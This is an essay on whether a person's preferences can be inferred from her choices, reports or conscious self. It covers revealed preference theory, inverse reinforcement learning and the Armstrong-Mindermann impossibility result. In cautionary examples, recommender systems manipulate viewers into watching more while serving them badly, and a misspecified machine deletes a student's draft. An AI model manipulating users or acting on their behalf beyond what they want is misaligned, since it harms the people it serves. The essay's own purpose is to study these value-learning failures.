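# Can a Person's Preferences Be Learned from the Conscious Self?

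## What is meant by a person's preferences and by the conscious self?

A preference is a person's ranking of one option or outcome above another. Economists use preferences to explain and predict what people buy, philosophers use them to say what makes a life go well, and researchers in artificial intelligence try to build machines that find out what people want and help them get it. All of them have to infer the ranking from evidence, which often conflicts because people say they want one thing and do another. When it does, some trust what people do, and others trust the conscious self, the part of a mind that can report its thoughts and regards them as its own.

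A student might say in the afternoon that she wants to study, spend the evening scrolling on her phone, and regret it at bedtime.

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy treats a preference as a subjective comparative evaluation, of the form "Agent A prefers X to Y". The student may well want both to pass her exam and to see what her friends have posted, but her preference depends on which she ranks higher, and that is harder to say.

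An observer who goes by her choices will say that she prefers scrolling to studying, since her books and her phone were both within reach and she picked up the phone. Economists call a ranking inferred from choices a revealed preference. Her stated preference, the ranking she reports when asked, is the reverse. Her endorsed preference is the one she wants, on reflection, to have and to act on. Her regret suggests that she endorses studying, but endorsement is a judgement rather than a feeling, and she might reach a different judgement after thinking it over. Suppose she concludes that the degree was her parents' idea and that she would rather drop it. Her statement that afternoon was still sincere, but it expressed a preference she does not endorse.

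Because hours pass between the student's statement and her choice, someone could argue that she isn't in conflict at all, and that she ranked studying first at four o'clock, scrolling first at nine, and studying first again at midnight. Whether to call this a change of preference or a failure to act on a preference she had all along depends on what we take a preference to be.

### A pattern in choices or a state of mind

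In *Preferences*, Guala traces the economists' quarrel over this back to the end of the nineteenth century. Economists had thought of utility as pleasure. Vilfredo Pareto and John Hicks redefined it as an index of preferences, and in 1938 Paul Samuelson tried to do without preferences too. He started from choices alone and imposed one restriction, the weak axiom of revealed preference: a person who selects one bundle of goods over another does not also select the second over the first. From this he recovered much of the standard theory of consumer demand. In 1950 Houthakker showed that further restrictions on choice yield the rest. A person whose choices obey all these restrictions buys exactly what she would buy if she were maximising some utility function, whether or not anything in her head resembles such a function.

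Dietrich and List (2016), in *Mentalism versus behaviourism in economics*, name the two positions that grew out of this. For a behaviourist, talk of preferences only re-describes behaviour. For a mentalist, preferences are real states of mind, as real as electrons, which physicists also cannot see directly. Dietrich and List are mentalists, and they point out that people conflate two claims under the name "revealed preference". The first is that economists should use only choices as evidence to test their theories. The second is that a preference is nothing more than the choices. A mentalist can accept the first claim and reject the second. The word "revealed" even suggests rejecting the second, since a choice that reveals something must reveal something other than itself.

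Beck (2024) notes in *The Specter of Revealed Preference Theory* that an economist can hold the behaviourist claim about the technical term "preference" and still mean something about her own mind when she tells a waiter that she prefers red wine to white. But Beck thinks the claim fails, mainly because of two old arguments.

The first argument is that choices depend on beliefs as well as preferences. Guala imagines two men who both eat at Pizza Bella Napoli. Vincent likes it best. Tony prefers Pizza Vesuvio but believes, perhaps wrongly, that it is closed tonight. They make the same choice despite having opposite preferences, so nobody can infer either man's preference from his choice without knowing what he believes. Likewise, if the student wrongly thought that her exam was a month away, her scrolling is little evidence of how she ranks her phone against passing.

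The other argument is that defining preference as choice makes causal explanations circular. Economists often say that people choose things because they prefer them. If preferring is just choosing, then "she scrolled because she preferred to scroll" means "she scrolled because she scrolled".

Behaviourists have an answer to the problem of belief. Thoma (2020, *In defence of revealed preference theory*) concedes that economists need some facts about the mind to say which options a person is choosing between, but still treats preference itself as behavioural. On this approach, an economist would model Tony as choosing among the restaurants he believes are open. The repair is coherent, but an observer who hopes to learn Tony's preferences by watching him must now know which restaurants he believes are open before she can infer anything from his walk to one of them.

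Dietrich and List discuss a case from the economist Amartya Sen that shows an advantage of mentalism. A dinner guest who likes large apples is offered a large, a medium and a small one, and politely takes the medium. When offered only the medium and the small, he takes the small. This breaks a standard condition of consistent choice, that an option chosen from a larger set should still be chosen when one of the other options is removed. No ranking of apples by size fits both choices, but the guest is hardly irrational. He may be following a rule of politeness, seeking his host's approval, or ranking apples together with their setting, so that "the biggest apple on the plate" is a different option from "an apple of that size at home". These explanations can all fit the same choices, but they differ about what goes on in his mind, and so about what he would say if asked to answer truthfully.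 Dietrich and List conclude that economists should widen their evidence to include verbal reports and psychological data, and this case supports that conclusion.

Mentalism does not make the conscious self the authority on a person's preferences, though. Dietrich and List rely on functionalism, the view that a state counts as mental because of the role it plays. A preference's role is to motivate action, and it can do this without the person noticing. Beck reports an example from Thoma's later work, which Thoma uses against mentalism. A woman drinks coffee one morning because she likes the taste, but before an important meeting she would have had tea to calm her nerves. To describe her consistently, a theorist has to attribute to her a ranking that puts coffee first on calm days and tea first on days with meetings, yet she had no such thought as she poured the coffee. Thoma takes this to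 count against theories on which preferences are attitudes that people consciously form before they choose. A functionalist can accept the observation and say that the ranking motivated her without her being aware of it.

A mentalist doesn't have to side with what the student said, either. The philosopher Daniel Hausman, one of the mentalists Thoma argues against, holds that preferences are total subjective comparative evaluations. "Total" means that the ranking takes in everything that moves the person to choose, including tiredness and craving as well as ambition, apart from her beliefs and the limits on what she can do. On that reading, the student's total evaluation at nine o'clock put the phone first, and her afternoon statement described either an earlier ranking or only part of the one she had. In everyday speech, though, a person can prefer one thing overall and do another out of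 weakness.

The two camps may also be more alike than their names suggest. Guala rejects both and takes preferences to be dispositions that depend on belief. Different things can have the same disposition for different underlying reasons, so even a committee can have a preference, though it has no human psychology. *Functionalism and the role of psychology in economics* argues that functionalist claims about the mind reduce to claims about which inputs produce which outputs. If so, the student has many dispositions, and someone still has to say which of them is her preference. For example, she tends to scroll when she is tired and the phone is beside her, and perhaps she tends to study when it is in another room.

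### Three senses of "conscious"

Like "preference", "conscious" is ambiguous. It can refer to what a person can report, what she feels, or what she counts as her own, so learning her preferences from her conscious self means something different in each case.

Suppose "the conscious self" refers to what the student can report. A learner would then interview her at length and write down everything she can tell, including the pull of the phone, which she can describe well. The record would miss whatever she cannot tell. If she avoids her books because she is afraid of discovering that she is bad at the subject, and is unaware of this fear, the record will not include it. The learner then has to decide whether a motive she cannot report should count.

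Philosophers use the word "qualia" for the felt qualities of experience, such as the boredom of a dull chapter or regret at midnight. A learner who goes by these does not need words, since a baby can be in pain without being able to say so. For the student, this approach could even favour the phone, if the evening felt better on the whole, regret included, than an evening of study would have felt. It could also miss preferences that have no particular feel. Dietrich and List set aside how mental states feel and keep to the role they play, which matters most for economics, so a preference in their sense might have little or no feel.

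People also reflect on their wants and disown some of them. The student can feel a strong pull toward her phone, report it, and still insist that it is no part of what she wants for herself. A learner instructed to follow her reflection counts the wish to study as her preference and leaves out the pull. This relies on her self-model, the picture her mind has of its own aims and workings, which may be wrong.

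The term "conscious self" combines what a person can report with what she regards as her own, and leaves out feeling. But people can report a good deal that they do not regard as their own. Anyone who proposes to learn from the student's conscious self should therefore say whether the craving she freely admits to counts as evidence of what she wants or should be discarded.

### Five sources of evidence

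Evidence about a person's preferences can come from her speech, private thoughts, behaviour, emotions and brain activity. The student might supply all five.

| Source | What it might show | What can distort it |
|---|---|---|
| Speech | She says that she wants to study | People shape their claims to suit the listener; she may tell her tutor one thing and a close friend another |
| Private thought | She thinks "ten more minutes" and plans to start at nine | People deceive themselves, and may be unable to put all that they want into words |
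| Behaviour | She scrolls until midnight | Habit and chance drive behaviour too, and two opposed wants can cancel out, so that she does nothing |
| Emotion | She laughs at a video, sighs at her textbook, regrets the evening | Feelings overstate urges that a person fights down and understate aims that she has reasoned her way to; people also hide and fake them |
| Brain activity | Some signal rises when the phone buzzes | Outsiders can seldom observe it, and somebody must decide which signals amount to wanting |

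Using more than one source is an old idea. Dietrich and List cite the economist John Harsanyi, who in 1955 named two indicators of the utility that other people attach to a situation: their actual choices and their expressions of satisfaction or dissatisfaction. Combining the two works for the dinner guest, whose choices look inconsistent until he explains that he was being polite.

The student's scrolling ranks her phone above the chapter, and her later regret ranks the chapter above her phone. She can fully explain her evening by saying that she was tired, the chapter was dull, and the phone was there, but both rankings remain. More evidence helps explain why she scrolled. It helps much less in deciding whether the scrolling or the regret reflects what she prefers, because the same question arises about each new piece of evidence.

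There is no general reason to expect the five to agree, because different pressures act on them. For example, an audience affects what the student says, while what is nearest to hand affects what she does. When two of them do agree, the agreement may be weaker evidence than it seems, since much of what she says out loud comes from what she has already told herself in private, and a mistake in one will turn up in the other. A learner could average all five, but it would have to choose weights, and giving speech more weight than behaviour already assumes that speech better reflects what she prefers. Some behaviour deserves no weight at all, such as a sleepwalker's route through the house, which doesn't show where she prefers to go.

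### Value learning

A machine that acts on the student's behalf has to resolve this ambiguity, although a friend of hers could live with it. Value learning is any method by which a machine infers what people want instead of working towards a fixed goal written by its designers. *What AI Safety Researchers Have Written About the Nature of Human Values*, by Turchin and Denkenberger, surveys 22 authors up to the start of 2019 and finds the economists' division in this field too. "Internalist" theories place values inside the brain, where they exist whether or not anyone finds a good way to learn them. "Behaviorist" theories hold that values appear only in behaviour, such as choosing or approving, and they generally don't separate a value from the method of extracting it. The difference matters because an internalist can say that a method ran perfectly and still got the person's values wrong,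 which is impossible if those values are defined as whatever the method extracts.

Many of these methods split a person into a reward function and a planner. The reward function gives each situation or action a number for how much she wants it, and the planner is the process, sensible or not, that turns those numbers into behaviour. Suppose the student's reward function gives studying a 10 and scrolling a 3, but her planner picks whatever is easiest to start, so she scrolls. She would also scroll if studying were a 3 and scrolling a 10, and her planner always picked the highest number. A machine that inferred the first pair might offer to lock her phone for the evening, while one that inferred the second might line up more videos. The researcher Stuart Armstrong, whose work Turchin and Denkenberger summarise, writes this as p(R) = p′(R′), where p is a planner and R a reward function, meaning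 that two different pairs produce the same behaviour. He has also proved that nothing about the reward function can be learned from behaviour alone.

Armstrong argues that choosing between the pairs requires a normative assumption, a premise about which parts of a person's behaviour or mind express what she wants, and that observations cannot supply it. One of his candidates is that feelings and expressions of regret carry true information about reward. Applied to the student, this assumption favours the story in which studying scores 10. Another candidate is to define a person's reward as the reward she models herself as having, which comes close to asking the reflective self. Turchin and Denkenberger have doubts about both. Someone could have a disorder that makes her regret every choice, and her regret would then not be evidence of her preferences. They also think that most people have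 nothing near a complete model of their own values, and that some might deny a correct description of their values.

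## Can preferences be read from behaviour alone?

Inferring what a person wants from what she does requires an assumption about how wants turn into actions, and watching more actions does not test that assumption. Behaviour still looks like the most dependable evidence of what a person wants, because anyone can observe it and acting usually means giving something up. A student who scrolls all evening gives up time she could have spent studying, whereas she gives up nothing by saying that she would rather study. Economists built a theory of preference on choices, and computer scientists later built learning machines on much the same idea, so both had to assume something about how wants lead to actions.

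### From choices to a ranking

Samuelson's weak axiom shows how to infer a ranking from choices. Suppose the student has six pounds for lunch, enough for either a sandwich or coffee and cake, and she buys the coffee and cake. This reveals that she ranks them above the sandwich, which she could also have afforded. If she buys the sandwich the next day, with the same prices and budget, she breaks the axiom, and no single strict ranking fits both lunches. An economist can then say that her tastes changed overnight, or that cake on Monday and cake on Tuesday are different goods, and her purchases are consistent with both explanations.

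The axiom only tests whether choices are consistent, and a person can be consistently mistaken. If the student scrolls every night, regrets it every night and never opens a book, her choices satisfy the axiom, and scrolling counts as what she most prefers. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, point out that revealed preference theory infers preferences from choices by assuming that people behave rationally. They think this is often an acceptable approximation. But a person can miss a goal she could have reached without having wanted to miss it.

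Sen objected that a choice reflects more than what a person wants. It also reflects her beliefs, as Tony's dinner at Pizza Bella Napoli did, and it can reflect what Sen called commitment, which is acting on a promise or principle even when she expects to be no better off for it. Suppose the student spends her Sunday helping a classmate revise because she said she would, though she would much rather have slept. Her choice implies that she prefers tutoring to sleep, and on Hausman's definition she does, since the promise is among the things that moved her. But a helper who concluded that she enjoys tutoring and arranged more of it would have misread her.

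The same problem arises in the laboratory, even when experimenters make the choice as simple as they can. In *Inferring Hidden Motives*, Stanley, Zhang and Lewis (2025) had people choose between two fixed splits of a payoff between themselves and a stranger, who could neither retaliate nor bargain. Someone who picks the split that is better for the stranger may be generous, may feel guilty about coming out ahead, or may not care which split is chosen. To separate these motives, Stanley and colleagues varied the payoffs at random over many rounds and compared 526 candidate formulas for how people value a split. They found that most people give a stranger's payoff some weight, but weight their own about nine times as heavily. Many varied choices can therefore reveal more than a single choice can, but the estimates still depend on an assumption that people usually pick the split they value more,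 and on a list of motives that the researchers drew up in advance. If the list has no separate term for altruism, concern for others shows up in the results as dislike of inequality.

Businesses rely on revealed preferences too. Netflix first tried to predict how customers would rate films, but later found it more useful to track what customers watched, as Gorman and Armstrong recount in *The dangers in algorithms learning humans' values and irrationalities* (2022). Gorman and Armstrong simulated a system that picks one video a day for a viewer. The viewer is more likely to finish a video if it suits her tastes or uses tricks that work on her, such as cliffhangers, but she benefits only from the match with her tastes. A system that knew both viewers' tastes and their weaknesses got them to finish about 77% of its videos and left them worse off than if they had done something else. A system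 that always picked the video they would like best got only 46% finished but left them better off. Gorman and Armstrong built the gap between watching and liking into the simulation, so the results don't show how wide that gap is among real viewers, but they do show how a system could become very good at getting people to watch while serving them badly.

### Inverse reinforcement learning

In reinforcement learning, a machine learns by trial and error to behave in ways that earn a high total reward. In inverse reinforcement learning, the machine observes behaviour and infers the reward function behind it. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell published an early algorithm for this in 2000. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Quantifying the Sensitivity of Inverse Reinforcement Learning to Misspecification*, distinguish two uses for the technique. An engineer who wants a robot to copy an expert driver can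 accept a wrong reward function as long as the robot drives well, but someone who wants to learn the driver's preferences needs the reward function to be accurate.

Either way, the machine needs a behavioural model, an assumption about how a reward function produces a policy. A policy is a rule that gives the person's action, or the probability of each possible action, in every situation. In the simplest model, the student always takes the action with the highest value, counting later rewards as well as immediate ones. This model doesn't allow for mistakes, so if she ranks scrolling first, it rules out even one evening with a book.

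A common and more forgiving model is Boltzmann rationality, on which people take better actions more often but not always. For the student's two options the formula is

P(scroll) = e^(β·V(scroll)) / (e^(β·V(scroll)) + e^(β·V(study)))

where V is the value of an option to her and β is a number, zero or above, for how closely her choices follow those values. If scrolling is worth 3 to her, studying is worth 1 and β is 1, she scrolls on 88% of evenings. If β is 0 she may as well toss a coin, and if β is 5 she almost never studies.

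A machine that observes her can work backwards from her choices to her preferences. If she scrolls on nine evenings out of ten, the odds are nine to one, so β times the difference in value must be the natural logarithm of 9, about 2.2. With β at 1, scrolling is worth 2.2 more than studying, and with β at 2 it is worth 1.1 more. Getting β wrong changes the size of the gap but not which option comes first. Skalse and Abate confirm that the Boltzmann model gives the right ranking of policies however wrong its β is.

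But the model only allows for random slips. Since β can't be negative, the model treats whatever she does on most evenings as what she values more, and another year of observations will only strengthen that inference. *Learning the Preferences of Ignorant, Inconsistent Agents* (Evans, Stuhlmüller and Goodman, 2016) mentions someone who smokes every day while wishing to quit. A model could predict every cigarette without identifying what this person values.

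### One policy, many planners

The Boltzmann formula is one assumption about the planner. Armstrong and Mindermann proved that an observer who makes no assumptions about the planner can learn nothing about the reward function from behaviour alone.

An observer with complete knowledge of a person's policy, π, could predict what she would do in every situation. No real observer will ever know this much. Her policy is the output of a planner p applied to a reward function R, so p(R) = π. The observer wants to infer R from π, but any pair (p, R) that yields π fits everything the person has done and everything she would do.

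For any reward function, even one that rewards eating gravel most highly, some planner turns it into the student's actual behaviour. For example, a planner could ignore the reward function and output π regardless. Every reward function therefore belongs to at least one pair that fits her behaviour perfectly, so her behaviour rules none of them out. The planner in this proof is plainly ridiculous, but somebody has to exclude such planners, because her behaviour alone doesn't exclude them.

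Further observation cannot help, because the observer already knows the whole policy. Nor can it help an observer who knows only part of the policy and updates by Bayes' rule to tell apart two pairs with the same policy. Evidence shifts the odds between two hypotheses only if it is more likely under one than the other, and every observation is equally likely under both pairs. If the observer starts out thinking one pair is three times as likely as the other, it will still think so after any number of observations.

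Researchers already knew of milder ambiguities in inverse reinforcement learning. Doubling every number in a reward function doesn't change which behaviour is best, but this is harmless because the ranking of options also stays the same. Some reward functions produce the same best behaviour in one environment, but an observer can tell them apart by watching a perfectly rational agent in others. If the agent might be irrational, watching her in more environments may not help.

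*Strong implication of preference uncertainty*, a post that follows up the paper, compares the situation with physics. A theory in which tiny invisible angels push every particle exactly as the equations of general relativity require would make the same predictions as general relativity, so no experiment could tell the two apart. That isn't a problem for a physicist, who needs only the predictions, but it is for a helper that has to choose between locking the student's phone and lining up more videos.

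### Four accounts of one evening

At nine o'clock the student can study, scroll or go to bed, and she scrolls. All four pairs in the table predict this.

| Account | Reward for studying, scrolling, bed | How the planner gets to scrolling | What a helper would do |
|---|---|---|---|
| Rational | 3, 10, 0 | It takes the highest number | Line up more videos |
| Anti-rational | −3, −10, 0 | It takes the lowest number | Send her to bed |
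| Impatient | 10, 3, 0 | It counts only a tenth of any reward that comes after tonight, so studying counts as 1 | Lock her phone |
| Indifferent | 0, 0, 0 | It picks scrolling whatever the numbers are | Nothing, since no outcome is better than another |

The anti-rational account reverses both the planner and the reward function of the rational account. Armstrong and Mindermann define the reverse of a planner, −p, as the planner that does with R what p would do with −R. If they give −p the reward function −R, the two minus signs cancel and the result is p(R) again. On this account, the student hates her evenings on the phone and reliably chooses what she hates.

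Suppose the student's flatmate leaves the phone in the kitchen and the student studies. This fits the impatient account, on which she wanted to study all along, but it can fit the other three as well. On the rational account, the walk to the kitchen lowers the value of scrolling by 8, from 10 to 2, so she picks studying, which is still worth 3. On the impatient account, the walk lowers scrolling to −5, well below the 1 that studying counts for. On the anti-rational account, the walk is a pleasure worth 8, which raises scrolling to −2, so studying is now the worst option and she picks it. The indifferent planner needs only a longer rule, which is to scroll if the phone is within reach and otherwise study. The experiment therefore doesn't separate the accounts, and the helpers still disagree, since the one that relies on the rational account would bring the phone back from the kitchen.

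Nothing she did rules out the possibility that she minds a short walk almost as much as she values an evening of videos. This may seem absurd, but only because of what we already believe about how much people mind walking to the kitchen.

A helper that can influence the student has a further problem, because its influence affects the behaviour it learns from. Armstrong and Mindermann give the example of a system that shows people manipulative advertisements and then infers from their purchases that they love the products. Suppose an app sends the student a notification whenever she opens a book, and she always picks up the phone. She may be rational and enjoy notifications, or her wants may not have changed and the app may have overridden them. Both explanations fit what she does, so an app that learned only from her behaviour could infer from its success in distracting her that she wanted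 the distraction.

### Why simplicity does not help

Scientists routinely have many theories that fit their data, and they prefer the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann's main contribution is an argument that this rule, Occam's razor, fails here. They measure the simplicity of a pair by its Kolmogorov complexity, the length of the shortest computer program that outputs a description of it.

A program that outputs any fitting pair needs only one short extra step to output the policy, which is to apply the planner to the reward function. So no fitting pair can be much simpler than the policy. The indifferent pair comes close to this limit, because it consists of the policy, an instruction to ignore the reward function, and a reward function of zero everywhere. Another pair that comes close has a reward function that gives 1 to whatever the student would do and 0 to everything else, and a planner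 that picks the highest immediate reward. This pair implies that she has never made a mistake. Armstrong and Mindermann call such pairs degenerate. A machine that looks for the simplest explanation would find one of them and learn nothing about how to help her.

The pair that people would recognise as a fair description of her, with sensible wants and familiar weaknesses, is probably longer. It has to specify her biases exactly. In an experiment that Armstrong and Mindermann cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers affected how much they would pay for goods. A full description of their planners would have to include the size of the effect and the reason it seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. It would also have to include answers to questions on which people disagree. Psychologists have found that Americans and Indians explain the same behaviour in systematically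 different ways. People also disagree about which choices are rational in the Allais paradox, a puzzle about gambles, and some change their minds when they hear an argument. The policy doesn't contain the answers to these questions, so whoever writes down the sensible pair has to add them, which makes it longer.

One objection is that if people really do have goals and habits of planning, the shortest way to describe what they do may be to state both and compute the result. Anyone who wrote out the indifferent pair in full would then have to include the sensible p and R, so the sensible pair would be at least as simple. Armstrong and Mindermann's answer has to be that the sensible pair contains judgements which the policy does not. They argue for this from examples and offer the conclusion as a conjecture. Reviewers for the machine-learning conference NeurIPS (2018) pressed them on it, and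 one complained that the submitted version assumed it without justification, though their reply persuaded that reviewer to raise the paper's score. The same reviewer found little new in the proof that behaviour alone leaves the reward function open, and thought the argument about simplicity was the important part.

Even if the objection succeeds, it does not rule out the anti-rational account, which is the sensible p and R with two minus signs added. The signs may make this account slightly longer, but program length depends on the programming language, and in some languages the anti-rational account would be shorter. A slight difference in length is therefore a poor basis for deciding whether the student loves or hates her evenings.

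### Models of biased people

If observation and simplicity are not enough, researchers have to build in normative assumptions. Evans and colleagues did this by building two weaknesses, false belief and hyperbolic discounting, into their model of how a person plans. Hyperbolic discounting is a way of valuing future rewards that makes people change their minds as the rewards get closer. In a simple version, a reward that is d days away counts for 1/(1 + d) of its full value. Such a person takes $100 today over $110 tomorrow, because tomorrow's money counts for only $55. Offered $100 in 30 days or $110 in 31, she prefers the $110, because it counts for about $3.44 and the $100 for about $3.23. When the thirtieth day arrives, she changes her mind and takes the $100.

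Evans and colleagues imagined two people with this weakness looking for lunch on a small grid of streets. Alice takes the shortest route to a vegetarian café, passes a donut shop on the way and goes in. They call her naive because she didn't foresee that she would give in. Beth, whom they call sophisticated, knows she would give in if she passed the shop, so she takes a longer route to the café. Their program calculates how probable many combinations of tastes, beliefs, discount rates and amounts of randomness are, given the route.

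In one test, the program was given three lunches in which a person chose donuts twice and the café once. Under a model that allows only random errors, these choices would imply a preference for donuts. The program could attribute the donuts to temptation and one of the routes to an attempt to avoid it, and it calculated a probability of 0.59 that the person prefers the café. Of 50 people shown the same lunches, 54% agreed, with a margin of error of 7 points, which is close to an even split. In another experiment, with 120 people, temptation was the most popular explanation of Alice's and Beth's routes, but those people had already seen evidence that both preferred the café. Evans and colleagues gave 71 other people no such history and didn't tell them that the walker knew what was open. In this group, explanations based on ignorance or simple preference were more popular than temptation.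 One such explanation was that the walker didn't know about a nearer donut shop.

These experiments show that a machine can interpret behaviour roughly as people do, but not that its interpretations are correct. Evans and colleagues themselves say that the field needs a standard other than human judgement. Their program is also still subject to Armstrong and Mindermann's result, because it does not consider most of the planners that fit the behaviour. Like the Boltzmann model, it uses a number that is never negative to represent how closely choices follow values. A negative number combined with reversed tastes would predict the same routes. Evans and colleagues reasonably excluded that possibility, but nothing in Alice's route to the donut shop justified excluding it.

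Designers who write human weaknesses into a model by hand may choose the wrong ones. *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (Shah, Gundotra and colleagues, 2019) describes a graduate student who starts a paper a month early, expects it to take two weeks, and misses the deadline after many late nights. She probably underestimated the work. A machine that modelled only hyperbolic discounting might instead infer that she enjoys writing all night, and delete her draft so that she could enjoy writing it again.

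Shah and colleagues therefore tried to have a neural network learn the planner from data. To get round the impossibility result, they still had to assume that a person plans in the same way across similar tasks, and either that what she wants in some of those tasks is already known or that her planning is close to the best possible. They then simulated twelve kinds of agent on small grids, some rational and some short-sighted, tempted, overconfident or erratic, and measured how much of the available reward a machine would earn for the agent by acting on what it had inferred. A machine that assumed perfect rationality earned 67% on average, and one that assumed Boltzmann rationality earned about 80%. A machine that learned the planner earned about 90% when it was given the rewards in some tasks, and 86% when it started from a near-rational planner instead.

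Without a near-rational planner as its starting point, the machine earned less than 3% of the reward. Yet for the perfectly rational agent, it predicted 72% of the moves on new grids, while the machine that started from a near-rational planner predicted 64% and earned 88% of the reward. So the machine that was much worse at inferring what the agent wanted was better at predicting its moves, as one would expect from Armstrong and Mindermann's result. No real people took part, and the networks planned so poorly that they lost much of what they gained by learning. A machine with an exact planner earned 98% when it correctly assumed a rational agent, but less than 9% when the agent made Boltzmann-style random errors.

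A person's biases can make her preferences easier to infer from her behaviour. *Human irrationality* (2021) describes a case with two rewards in different directions and a hole that makes going for either of them risky. A rational person keeps away from the hole whichever reward she values more, so her behaviour doesn't reveal her preference. An over-optimistic person takes the chance and heads for the one she values more. An observer can therefore learn more from her than from the rational person, but only if the observer knows that she is over-optimistic.

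### When the model of the person is slightly wrong

No model of a person will ever be exactly right, and Skalse and Abate show mathematically that a small mistake in the model can lead to a large mistake about what she wants. They measure the error on a scale from 0 to 1, where 0 means that the true and the inferred reward functions rank all policies in the same order. If the machine gets the person's discount rate even slightly wrong, the error can reach about 0.5, which means the two reward functions are almost unrelated. The same can happen if it is slightly wrong about the effects of her actions.

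Suppose, for example, the machine assumes that the student values a reward tomorrow at 0.9 of the same reward today. One possible, if strange, reward function gives her 900 points for entering the library and takes away 1,000 when she leaves the next day. At the assumed rate, the loss is worth 900 today, so the two cancel, and the machine can't tell from her behaviour whether these points are part of what she wants. But if her true rate is 0.91, the loss is worth 910, and the reward function in effect penalises her 10 points for going to the library. If the points were a thousand times larger, the penalty would outweigh everything else she cares about.

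This result shows what could happen in the worst case. A machine restricted to ordinary-looking reward functions would never consider the one in the example. Skalse and Abate suggest such a restriction, but warn that it might exclude what the person really wants. They conclude that people should use inverse reinforcement learning cautiously, check the reward functions it infers, and perhaps combine it with other kinds of data.

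*Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2022) found that a machine that assumes perfect rationality can't tolerate any mistake about the person, while one that assumes Boltzmann rationality can tolerate many kinds. *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2024) works out which kinds are safe if the aim is to identify the best policies. Its guarantee doesn't cover people who take worse actions more often than better ones, and the student is one of them if she really does want to study.

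More recently, *Machine Theory of Mind and the Structure of Human Values* (de Font-Reaulx, 2025) proposed inferring a person's wants from her other wants as well as from her behaviour. If Ben takes a tin of anchovies off a shelf, he may want anchovies, or he may want tuna and have misread the tin. If he is already known to hate anchovies, the machine can guess that he made a mistake. If Miriam gets a flu jab, the machine can infer that she wants to avoid the flu, and then predict how she would feel about things she has never had a chance to choose. This is useful because most of what people care about never comes up in their choices. But the method needs some reliable knowledge of their wants to begin with, and it assumes that people want the means to their ends. The paper also leaves open what a machine should do for someone who smokes only because he falsely believes that smoking is harmless.

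### How people manage it

People work out what others want every day without trouble, so this argument may seem too strong. De Font-Reaulx has never met Emmanuel Macron's cousin, yet he is sure the cousin does not want a scorpion in the bedroom tonight. Similarly, nobody who watches the student sigh at midnight takes the anti-rational account seriously.

Armstrong and Mindermann reply that their result applies to human observers too. If people agree about what someone wants, they must share assumptions that they did not get from watching behaviour. One example from Gorman and Armstrong is that a person who is red in the face and shouting insults at you is probably angry, and that this is not a good thing. Others concern conflicts within one person, such as the assumption that her moral values matter more than her tastes, or that her unconscious prejudices should not count. Most of these assumptions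 are so obvious that programmers may put them into a system without noticing, when they label data or correct what looks like an error. Gorman and Armstrong doubt that anyone could write out the full list.

The reply convincingly explains why people agree, but it doesn't show that they are right. Even if evolution has tested our assumptions, because people who misread others got cheated or left out, that test mostly rewards predicting what others will do. Accounts that give the same predictions would pass it equally well. *Preferences as an (instinctive) stance* draws a related contrast with the philosopher Daniel Dennett, who thought that we treat things as having beliefs and desires because this helps us predict them. When the aim is to give someone what she wants, a way of interpreting her can predict her behaviour well and still be the wrong one to act on.

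Shared assumptions can also be wrong about things that observation can settle. The people in Stanley and colleagues' experiments made their own choices and predicted each other's. They expected a typical stranger to mind being behind more than being ahead, but by the researchers' estimates most people's choices showed the opposite. Repeated observation let them correct their picture of a particular stranger because they already assumed that people usually choose what they value more, an assumption that more rounds would not have tested.

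### What counts as a mistake

In 2015 Paul Christiano, a researcher on AI safety, described what he calls "the easy goal inference problem". A machine has unlimited computing power and a complete table of what a person would do after any sequence of experiences, and the problem is to find a method it could use to reach a reasonable approximation of what that person wants. Christiano calls this the easy problem because it removes the shortage of data and computing power that real systems face, but he considers it wide open.

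A more accurate model is better for most purposes, but a perfectly accurate model of the student would only let a machine do what she does, including the scrolling. To serve her better, the machine has to distinguish her mistakes from the rest of her behaviour, so Christiano argues that the model of her errors is "the main affair" and not a detail to add later. He expects such a model to be at least as hard to write as a complete model of human behaviour. A machine also can't learn it from data in the usual way, because accuracy doesn't separate the good part of a decision from the bad part. A simple model of error works for narrow tasks such as driving across town, where people are close enough to rational, but not for designing a city or running a company. A scientist might look for a principled answer in what the brain evolved to do, but that answer would probably be reproductive success,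 which is not what the student means by what she wants.

A reader's comment on *Strong implication of preference uncertainty* shows that two helpers could both predict a person's behaviour perfectly and still infer different preferences, because they have different models of error. If someone drinks coffee every morning, one helper might conclude that she would rather not but cannot wake up without it. She has never tried heroin, but if she did, she would probably behave as though she wanted more, so the other helper might conclude that her abstinence is a mistake.

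Christiano's table already includes what she would say in reply to any question, so asking her what she wants only yields more behaviour for the machine to interpret. Her answers could be honest and well-informed reports of what she wants, attempts to please whoever is asking, or guesses about herself, and the table would be the same in each case. Giving her answers more weight than her choices is therefore a normative assumption, and how reasonable it is depends partly on how well people know what they want.

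## How well do people know what they want?

People can often say accurately which features of their options they care about, but they are poor at saying what caused a particular choice. "Why did you do that?" can be a request for either, so a learner that asks the student questions to fill in what her behaviour doesn't show has to decide which of the two it is asking about.

It could ask what she wants, and she would say that she would rather pass her exam than keep up with her friends' posts. To answer, she has to know how she ranks her options. It could ask why she picked up her phone at nine o'clock, and she might say that the chapter was dull. That question requires her to know what caused her action. Or it could ask how much she would enjoy an evening of studying tomorrow, which requires her to know how she will feel in a situation that hasn't come up yet. She could easily have one kind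 of knowledge without the others. A man who walks past a bakery can know that he is hungry without knowing that the smell made him hungry, and he can still be wrong about whether he will enjoy a second bun.

### Explaining a choice

The best-known evidence against self-knowledge is about whether people know the causes of their choices. *Telling More Than We Can Know* (Nisbett and Wilson, 1977) describes a mock consumer survey in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. They picked the pair on the far right almost four times as often as the pair on the far left, but nobody gave its position as a reason. When the interviewer asked whether position could have affected their choice, nearly everyone denied it.

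Nisbett and Wilson argue that people explain their choices by applying a theory about what usually causes such choices, not by observing how they made them. People would say they liked a pair of stockings for its weave rather than its position on a table, because only the weave seems a believable reason. Someone who says he enjoyed a party because he liked the people there may only have asked himself why people enjoy parties, and then checked that the people he most dislikes weren't there. His explanation may well be true, since many such theories are, but a stranger could have guessed it.

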